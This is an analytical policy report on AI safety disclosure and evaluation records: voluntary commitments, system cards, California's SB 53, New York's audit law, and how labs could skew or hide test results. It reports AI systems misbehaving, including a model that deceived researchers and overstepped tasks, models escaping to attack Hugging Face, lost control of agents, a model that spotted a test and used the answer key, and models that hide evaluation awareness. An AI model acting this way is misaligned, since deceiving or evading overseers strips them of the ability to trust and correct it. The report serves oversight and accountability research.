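The most systematic study of public promises covers the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The eight commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats and whether it reports safety evaluations. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they counted only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

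The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the top six scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%, or about eight of the 48 points available to the 16 companies across three indicators. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. A company may also have a good reason not to disclose how it detects insider threats.

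A score of zero on an indicator means the search found no adequate public evidence. The company might still have kept its promise, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Suppose a company does 24 of the 30 things measured but has published evidence of only 15, so it scores 50%. If a new law made it publish evidence of all 24, its score would rise to 80% even though its practices had not changed.

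The study also has no measurement from before 2023, so OpenAI may have scored well because it changed its practices to keep its promises or because it was already doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed what they did. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance, so the study is weak evidence about legal duties enforced by a regulator. It does show that more than a year after well-known companies made public promises to a government, outsiders could not tell whether about half of those promises had been kept.

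### Reports at release

A duty to publish a system card with each new model should make the developer finish its tests before the launch. When cards were voluntary, developers sometimes released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card on April 16, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card on August 20, six weeks later.

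Because the card came out three weeks after the launch, users had the model for that time without being able to read about its risks, and Google could no longer use outside criticism of the card to decide whether to release the model. The delay does not prove that the testing was late, since Google may have finished its evaluations before the launch and taken three weeks to write them up.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required AI laboratories to publish documentation when they release a model. Complaints about OpenAI's releases in 2026 have mostly concerned what its system cards left out, which suggests that the cards existed. This is consistent with the law having ended the worst delays, but complaints about one company are weak evidence. A much better test would compare the release date of every frontier model with the date of its system card, before and after January 2026.

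OpenAI's decision about GPT-4.1 also points to a gap, because a developer that decides for itself whether a model is a "frontier" model also decides whether it owes a report. SB 53 partly closes this gap by replacing that judgment with a threshold of computing power. The threshold is harder to dispute, but the developer still calculates how much computing power it used.

### What the cards leave out

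*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores the documents on AI models by whether they cover the right subjects. Its list of topics is worth 100 points in total, including 25 for safety evaluation and 20 for critical risks such as biological weapons. A program searched the public documents on 50 models, and three language models then classified each topic by majority vote as covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

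The leading laboratories scored about 80 points, and most providers scored below 60. The largest losses were in safety topics. Coverage of deception was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the available points for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and 58% for child safety.

This method gives a developer points for writing about a topic, whether or not it ran a good test. xAI was in the top group even though it published its Grok 4 card six weeks late, because the list gives no points for publishing on time. The weights are also debatable, since the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, earn one point and a model's distribution forms earn two. The study is useful for finding which topics developers leave out, but it is a poor guide to which laboratory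 is safest.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at models that anyone can download and run. They took the 500 most-downloaded on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a model card, or 99.6%, and 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety. The researchers then searched the cards for words connected with particular risks:

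| Risk | Models whose card contained a related word | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 288 | 58% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 256 | 51% |
| Harmful bias | 183 | 37% |

Searching for words is a lenient test, because a card can pass with a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" and no test results. Chae and colleagues found many such disclaimers, with no account of how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

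How often a model was downloaded had almost no relation to how much safety information its card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google publishing fuller cards than Alibaba's Qwen. If users were rewarding careful documentation, popular models should have had better cards. The result suggests that user demand will not lead developers to add the missing safety information, which is an argument for a legal duty.

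Existing duties would not apply to most of these models, though. Chae and colleagues note that the disclosure rules in California and the EU apply mainly to models above certain thresholds of computing power, and many downloadable models are far below them. Developers of the 500 models they studied therefore publish cards by custom and choose what to include. Nearly all publish a card, but the safety content varies widely.

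### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. It did so because internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to go beyond its assigned tasks.

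This is the best recent case of a test changing a release. OpenAI gave up something valuable, because it expected the model to handle complex tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier the same month.

The duty to publish is harder to credit for the cancellation. If OpenAI had released the model, it would probably have had to describe these results in a system card. A reporting duty could work this way, because few companies would want to sell a product with such embarrassing published results. But OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's own standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI was also under investigation in California over the Hugging Face attack at the time, and a second escape would have been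 disastrous for the company. Any of these reasons could have been enough for OpenAI to cancel the model.

### Incident reports

A duty to report incidents should make a laboratory watch for them, warn the people affected and fix the cause. SB 53 shortens its usual reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The July attack on Hugging Face fell outside these rules, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. SB 53 therefore did not require the summer's most important AI incident reports. This is a mildly encouraging sign for voluntary disclosure, but Hugging Face also knew about the attack, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. California's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of the cases in which it lost control of AI agents.

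Legislators narrowed the duty before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they limited certain categories of critical incident to those that cause harm. A model's escape that injured nobody might have counted under the earlier wording. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Removing contractors matters because outside testers are often contractors and may see an incident before a regulator does.

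The public also cannot yet see what developers have reported under the law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must publish anonymized annual summaries, but only from January 2027. If the first summary lists no incidents, it could be because developers had none, because they missed some, or because the definition was too narrow to cover those that occurred. The Hugging Face case makes the last explanation quite likely.

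### Confidential risk assessments

SB 53 requires developers to send California confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally. This requirement should lead a company to test a model before its own staff rely on it, and to add safeguards if the tests go badly. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the analysis for the California Assembly.

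*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief of global affairs, describes two new measures for the company's Astra model. Monitors check everything the model does in a task, including its written reasoning, and the model must pass an evaluation for misaligned behavior before more OpenAI staff can use it.

The timing suggests that the duty did not produce these measures. It had applied for more than six months when OpenAI's models escaped in July, and on the default schedule the company would already have sent the state about two rounds of summaries. OpenAI described the new checks on September 9, about seven weeks after the attack. The company may have chosen a different schedule, and work on the summaries may have helped its staff see what was missing, but the escape is a much better explanation for the change than the duty.

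Confidentiality makes this duty almost impossible for outsiders to evaluate, because they cannot tell whether the summaries are careful or empty, or whether state officials ever sent one back with questions. The EU's Code of Practice has a milder form of this problem, since the public sees at most summaries of the safety reports. The FDA's files are also confidential, but they at least lead to public warning letters. California could do something similar by publishing how many summaries it received, how many it questioned and whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

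### Outside evaluators and New York City's audit law

Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. This could push a laboratory to involve outsiders earlier and give them more access and information, because a developer that reports no outside testing looks bad next to a rival that reports some. But a developer can also comply by stating that no outsider was involved.

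Some disclosure of this kind predates the law. GPT-5's August 2025 system card describes testing by several outside organizations, as Mamirov and colleagues note. There is no clear case in which having to disclose an evaluator's role led a laboratory to give that evaluator more access or to act on a finding. Future audit duties may provide better evidence. A bill that Illinois lawmakers sent to their governor in 2026 would introduce third-party audits, according to CIO Dive.

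For now, the closest test of requiring organizations to publish outside assessments of AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

The audits compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

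impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women for an interview, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the documents the law requires at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports at 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants at 13 (3.3%).

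The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that decides it is not covered publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

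Almost all the published audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose private audit showed a ratio of 0.7 had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply to it and not publish the result. The published audits could therefore look good even if many tools were biased.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department therefore missed even some possible violations that were visible in public documents.

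New York's law covers thousands of employers that buy software, while SB 53 covers a handful of developers that journalists and advocacy groups watch closely, so a large AI laboratory would find it much harder to publish nothing. Fines in New York start at $500, which is trivial even compared with SB 53's maximum. The problem of scope carries over to AI laboratories, because OpenAI has twice avoided producing a document or adding a safeguard by deciding that a rule did not apply, first with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may have been right both times, but outsiders had little to check its judgment against.

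### The author of twelve safety reports

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in early October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, blaming the company's "broken" culture rather than a missing rule.

Robinson's essay described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but its main complaint was that OpenAI, sprinting from launch to launch, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing products and improving its safeguards when problems appeared. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and warned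 that the failures were growing as models became more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

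Robinson's account is one person's testimony, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. OpenAI's reply describes measures it was still putting in place, so it does not really contradict him. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's launch, announced days before his essay, is better evidence for the company because it shows that a bad test result could stop a major product.

He had led the writing of a dozen of the reports, so he was unusually well placed to judge what they achieved, and he still thought the company moved too fast. His view is consistent with the possibility that a laboratory can publish detailed, honest reports on schedule while the schedule leaves too little time for care. A system card lists the tests that a company ran before launch, but it is less likely to mention a test that someone proposed and the team had no time to run.

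Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup so that a single human error cannot cause a disaster. Nuclear plants also depend on written procedures and records, so his position is not an argument against documentation. He found that OpenAI lacked the time and caution that would make such records useful.

### OpenAI's request to California

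Six weeks before Robinson resigned, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post on August 21, the company's global affairs team called the law an "important foundation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training or evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

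Under the proposal, developers would watch only for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. A model that sabotaged research inside its own laboratory would not clearly count, although SB 53 already covers some kinds of deception. In September, Lehane added that companies should promptly notify affected organizations in writing when a model breaks in during development and accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data.

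The request reversed the position Lehane took in August 2025, when he wrote to California's governor asking the state to recognize compliance with federal and international safety frameworks (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). His September 2026 statement lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but according to The Next Web, the company backed the bill only after the governor signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, called OpenAI's description of its support "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers are not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

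Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find the cost harder to bear. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But SB 53 already exempts small companies from its main duties, which weakens the objection about competition. The new duties would apply to a start-up only if it grew very large or legislators extended them to small companies.

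The cost of monitoring is also a reason to make it compulsory, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web made this point about voluntary pauses, asking whether anyone thought xAI would ever slow down by choice. If every large developer has to pay for monitoring, none of them loses much by doing it properly.

Unlike most of SB 53, OpenAI's proposed amendment would require safety work directly. The current law requires a developer to describe whatever monitoring it does, and the description can cover very little. The amendment would require the developer to monitor its models during training, and the records would show whether it had. Drug validation rules likewise require both the work and the record.

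OpenAI made the request near the end of California's legislative session. None of the four state bills that Lehane endorsed on September 9 would add the monitoring duty, though two concern independent assessors and auditors. By then OpenAI had voluntarily expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training and evaluation.

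## What an auditable AI safety test record contains

A law that made laboratories test or monitor their models would still have to specify which records they must keep. A safety record is auditable if a competent outsider could use it to reconstruct the test run, count the runs the laboratory left out, and detect any later changes. Counting the missing runs is usually hardest. A system card describes the results the developer chose to publish, and as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad results.

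### The lowest of five runs

Suppose a laboratory may release a model if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks. The model's true success rate is 22%, so it ought to fail. But its answers vary from one run to the next, and sometimes it will solve 19 or fewer by luck. If it has a 22% chance on every task, and its result on one task does not affect the others, the chance that a single run passes is:

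P(19 or fewer) = sum over k from 0 to 19 of C(100, k) × 0.22ᵏ × 0.78¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 27.8%

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 100. Now suppose staff make five independent runs and report only the lowest score. The model fails only if all five runs score 20 or more, so its chance of passing is:

1 − (1 − 0.278)⁵ = 80.4%

| Runs made | Chance that the lowest score is below 20 |
|---|---|
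| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 96% |

A team can benefit from repeated runs without deliberately choosing the lowest score. It might blame a score of 24 on a badly worded prompt, fix the prompt and run the test again. If the fix makes no real difference and the team stops at the first pass, it also has an 80% chance of passing within five runs. Drug laboratories raised their chance of passing in the same way when they retested failing samples until one passed.

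These figures assume independence. Real runs usually repeat the same 100 tasks, and the model may solve some every time and others never. Suppose it always solves 12 tasks, never solves 68, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. Its average is still 22, but its score varies less, so a single run passes 13% of the time and the lowest score from five runs passes 51% of the time. If it solved the same 22 tasks in every run, rerunning the test would never produce a pass. Outsiders need to see several runs to tell how much a score depends on luck.

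Suppose the five scores were 24, 21, 26, 19 and 20, and only the fourth run passed. The laboratory could publish 60 accurate pages about that run, with every prompt, setting and transcript, without mentioning the four that failed. A five-line register giving the date, model version and score of each run would show the failed runs and the average of 22. If the protocol had required the average of all five runs to be below 20, the model would have had a 13% chance of passing.

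The register also changes how much evidence a pass provides. A safer model with a true success rate of 15% passes a single run 89% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the laboratory has the safer model rather than this one by about 3.2. With the same five runs, a pass on the lowest score multiplies those odds by only 1.2, while a pass on the average multiplies them by almost 8.

### What the record should contain

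For the invented evaluation, a complete record would have nine parts:

| Item | In the example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and pass mark, fixed before the first run | 100 tasks, five runs, average below 20 | A standard that staff chose after seeing the scores |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | An identifier for the tested model, and any differences from the released one | A test of an older, weaker or more heavily guarded model |
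| Register of every run, including aborted ones | Five complete runs, and one that staff stopped after 50 tasks | Retesting until the model passes |
| Prompts, tools and limits | Instructions, web access, time and attempts allowed for each task | Conditions that changed between runs |
| Effort to draw out the model's full ability | Methods tried, hours spent and the score with each method | A low score from a half-hearted test |
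| Raw transcripts | Every attempt at every task | Invented results, and crashes or refusals that staff counted as inability |
| Grader and its agreement with people | The grading program's version, and its errors in each direction | A grader that misses correct solutions |
| Deviations | The reason for stopping the sixth run, written that day | Bad results that staff dismissed as mistakes |
| Release decision | Who decided, when, with which results, and who disagreed | A test that played no part in the decision |

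The register should include aborted runs because staff can see unfavorable results before a run finishes. If the model has solved 14 of the first 50 tasks, staff could stop the run, call it a technical failure, and later report truthfully that they had published every completed run. Some technical failures will be real, so the record needs a reason written when the run was stopped.

The transcripts show why the model failed a task. Suppose it solves 18 of the 100 tasks, which is a pass, but refuses to attempt 40. It solved 30% of the tasks it tried. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, someone who got around the refusals could expect the model to solve about 30 of the 100. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard addresses this problem by requiring developers to disclose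 which safeguards were active during a test and whether testers tried to get around them.

Grading errors can be harder to spot. An automated grader, usually another AI model, often marks long answers to technical tasks because expert graders are slow and expensive. Suppose the grader misses 15% of correct solutions and makes no other mistakes. A model that solves 22 tasks will then score 18.7 on average and pass a single run about 59% of the time. Yet the grader would agree with human experts on almost 97% of answers, because most answers are wrong and it marks all of those as wrong. Even Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.90, which most readers would consider excellent. The record should therefore give the share of correct solutions that the grader missed as well as the overall agreement.

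The date of the release decision can show that a test had no effect on it. If executives approved the release on Monday and the last test run finished on Wednesday, the result of that run could not have influenced them. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

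### Detecting later changes

A laboratory that keeps the record on its own computers can edit it, but cryptographic hashes make such edits detectable. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same string. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, recommend recording hashes or digital signatures at several points in the history of an AI system's data, so that auditors can check for tampering. A hash can only reveal changes made after someone calculated it, so a laboratory that waits until the end of a project to calculate hashes could alter its files first without detection.

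An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H stands for the hashing method. If someone changes the score of run 2 from 21 to 18, the hashes of entries 2 through 5 no longer match. But a laboratory that controls the whole log could recalculate all of them. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to send the latest hash to an outside party as soon as each run ended. The outside party records the date and doesn't need to see the transcripts. If the laboratory later rewrites the log, its new hashes will not match those the outside party holds.

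An outside timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Before testing, a laboratory could timestamp five protocols with pass marks of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, then present whichever suited the result. To prevent this, the outside party would have to accept only one protocol for each named test and record any change to it as an amendment.

Unlogged runs are a more serious problem, because staff could first try the test on a computer that isn't connected to the log. An outsider could make this harder by holding the tasks and releasing a new set for each registered run. An auditor could also compare the register with the laboratory's records of computer use, since 100 long tasks leave traces in billing and scheduling systems. A determined laboratory might still hide a run among its ordinary work, especially if the test needed little computing.

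An auditor can check whether reported results are real by rerunning a random sample of the evaluations. If a laboratory reports 30 evaluations, three of them invented, and the auditor reruns five, the chance of picking at least one invented evaluation is about 43%. That may be enough to deter a laboratory with a lot to lose, provided the auditor can still get the exact model that staff tested.

Reruns are much worse at exposing selective reporting. The score of 19 in the example was a real result, and a rerun that scored 23 would not contradict it. Even if ten reruns averaged 22, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 tasks either way, too wide to establish that the true rate was above the limit. Only the register would show that the laboratory had four other results.

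All these tools protect false log entries as well as true ones. An invented transcript still has a valid hash, and a timestamp would show only that the transcript existed before a certain date.

### Models that recognize a test

A complete and honest record can still mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects examples published by AI laboratories. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. In separate work, Anthropic examined models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations.

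Recognition raised the BrowseComp score. In a safety test the greater worry is that it lowers the score, because the model behaves better than usual or hides what it can do. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference as:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in ordinary use

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer's limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model passes the test but schemes in 25% of cases in ordinary use, which is over the limit.

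More runs of the same test would not reveal this, because they would only measure the 5% more precisely. The developer has to record results from realistic and artificial scenarios separately, which would add one column to the register, because a single average can hide the difference between them. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models, one that shows a behavior in every artificial scenario and no realistic one, and another that shows it half the time in both. A test with equal numbers of each kind gives both models 50%. For some dangerous tasks, though, there may be no ordinary use to imitate, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would then leave the safety claim undetermined.

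Transcripts help when a model writes that it suspects a test, but models seem to suspect tests more often than they mention it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from an Anthropic system card.

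Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could detect when the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol then showed, for each answer, whether the model had recognized a test. The researchers tried three kinds of tools without giving them the meaning of the symbol, and none could reliably predict when it would appear.

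An auditor therefore cannot yet rely on such tools to certify that a model did not notice a test. But the trained model is an artificial case, and the tools might do better or worse with a model that learns to recognize tests without special training. When its instructions identified it as one of the models from the documents, the trained model marked 99.7% of questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5% on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, and none on a test of harmful tasks carried out with tools. It seems to have responded mainly to questions that looked like an exam.

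Evidence on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a suspected test and 39% when it did not. Two other open models differed in the same direction. This is only a correlation, since the tasks that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and it poured. Experiments that change the reasoning directly are better evidence. In one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open models in which adding or removing such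 reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers.

### Weak tests and irrelevant tests

Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Tools, better prompts and extra attempts can all raise a score. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of succeeding at each dangerous task and fairly passes a test that allows one attempt per task. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, a user who can try three times and recognize a working answer would succeed on 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, of the tasks. Even with a flawless test record, the pass would be weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

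The answer format can also hide a model's progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a test on troubleshooting virus experiments. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer from several, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format that required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was not concealment. But a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one.

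An outsider can judge elicitation only if the record describes it in detail. McCaslin and colleagues require at least a list of methods, and for full marks they also require the prompts, limits on time and text, sampling settings and details of any extra training. Even a detailed list cannot prove that nobody will find a better method after release. The most useful entry may be the score with each method, because a score that was still rising when the testers stopped suggests that they had not reached the model's limit.

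Some tests may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan and reason, as Reed and colleagues note. A model could do badly on a quiz about pathogens and still be good at fixing a failed experiment, which may be the help an attacker needs most.

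A similar fault can develop when a company uses a system at a new site. A consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company's AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, where words such as "sterile" signaled danger. When the company also used it at a packaging site, whose reports did not contain those words, it rated every deviation medium or low. The quality team approved each rating because each looked reasonable on its own. Someone found the fault only by comparing several months of ratings across sites.

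Scores also need a baseline. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found the model ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. The comparison is imperfect because at least one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. Still, a developer might make a different release decision if it knew that a model outperformed experts, rather than only that it outperformed the previous model.

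### STREAM and the draft Annex 22

No existing standard covers the whole record, but two come close to covering different parts of it. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is a voluntary checklist of 28 criteria for published reports. *Annex 22* is a draft addition to Europe's GMP guidelines, covering AI models that drug makers use in critical parts of manufacturing. PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, worked on the draft with the European Commission, and it went out for consultation in 2025.

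| | STREAM | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The developer reports any thresholds and whether it set them before the test | An expert defines the criteria, and the firm approves them before testing |
| Repeated tests | The number of runs behind the published figures | Which data the firm used for testing, when and how many times |
| Deviations | Changes to the test designer's recommended method | Every departure from the plan, with an investigation and justification |
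| Evidence | An example question and answer in the report | The firm keeps the test data, all test documents and the access logs |
| Hazardous details | The developer may omit them if an independent party confirms that it has seen them | No provision |

STREAM's criterion on repeated runs covers only the runs included in the published statistics. McCaslin and colleagues encourage a plot of results from all runs but do not require it. A laboratory like the invented one could make five runs, publish only the lowest result, and satisfy the criterion by reporting one run. Pre-registration, in which the developer tells the public or a credible outsider beforehand how it will interpret the results, would help if the developer also committed to a number of runs.

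The Annex 22 rule on recording how many times a firm used its test data is much closer to a register. However, PIC/S wrote the annex only for models that always give the same output for the same input. Rerunning such a model unchanged on the same data would produce the same score, so the main danger is that developers keep adjusting it until it passes. A large language model's score can vary between runs, so a count of tests would guard against passing by luck as well as by adjustment.

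The draft bars large language models from critical uses, and drug makers have objected. Paris reports that by April 2026 the EMA had finished reviewing comments on the annex, and that many favored judging each use by its risk instead of banning a technology. According to its announcement page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1 to gather expert evidence on whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in critical work. Pharmaceutical Online reports that the EMA said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year, so the ban may still change.

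Lifting the ban would not make the annex's tests easy to apply. Firms must keep test data separate from training data, but Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the contents of a language model's training data are unknown. A drug maker that buys access to such a model may be unable to show that the model has never seen the test data. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that had seen the answers would usually score higher and cause a false alarm. Training the model to refuse the test's questions would lower the score and make the model look safer than it is.

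Reed and colleagues scored reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these three reports, all from spring 2025, because they were unusually detailed for the time. Of the 23 criteria scored, 16 were partly met by at least one report, which suggests that each company could improve by copying the others. But no report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, and none specified what result would have overturned its conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. All three researchers helped write the standard, though they sent their scores to the companies for comment.

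STREAM is designed to measure only the quality of reporting, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer project, scores developers' documentation for completeness. A file can have every field filled in and still omit four out of five test runs.

### Cost, secrets and access in stages

Storage is unlikely to cost much. If each attempt at a task produced a megabyte of text, five runs of 100 tasks would fill 500 megabytes. Expert grading costs more. In a sample report illustrating McCaslin and colleagues' standard, graders spend eight minutes on each answer. At that pace, three graders would need a combined 40 hours for one run and 200 hours for five. Having people check only 10% of an automated grader's work would cut this to 20 hours, but the sample would contain only about 11 correct solutions, too few to estimate precisely how many the automated grader misses. It makes sense to follow the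 FDA's approach to software and spend the most on tests whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

Outside access also creates security risks. The most dangerous documents in this record may be the transcripts of the 22 solved tasks, because they contain working answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an evaluator could use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out details of the model's design. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model that never refuses requests to plan a cyberattack.

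Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. At the first, evaluators can question the model and see its answers but get little background information. At the second, they also get substantial information about the model and limited access to its internal workings. At the third, they have full access, including the ability to train the model further. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the standards the Code mentions.

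The record could be opened in similar stages. The public could see the protocol, pass mark, model version, register of runs, grader's error rates and release decision. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could see the prompts, tools, deviations and transcripts with the dangerous steps removed. A few cleared specialists, perhaps at a government institute, could read the full transcripts on the laboratory's premises. They would also have to confirm that the edited copies matched the originals apart from the removed steps, because removing a passage changes a file's hash.

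This arrangement would make the register public while keeping the dangerous material confidential, because five dates and five scores contain no instructions for making a weapon. A rival might learn something about the laboratory's schedule from them, but the laboratory could wait until the model's release to publish them.

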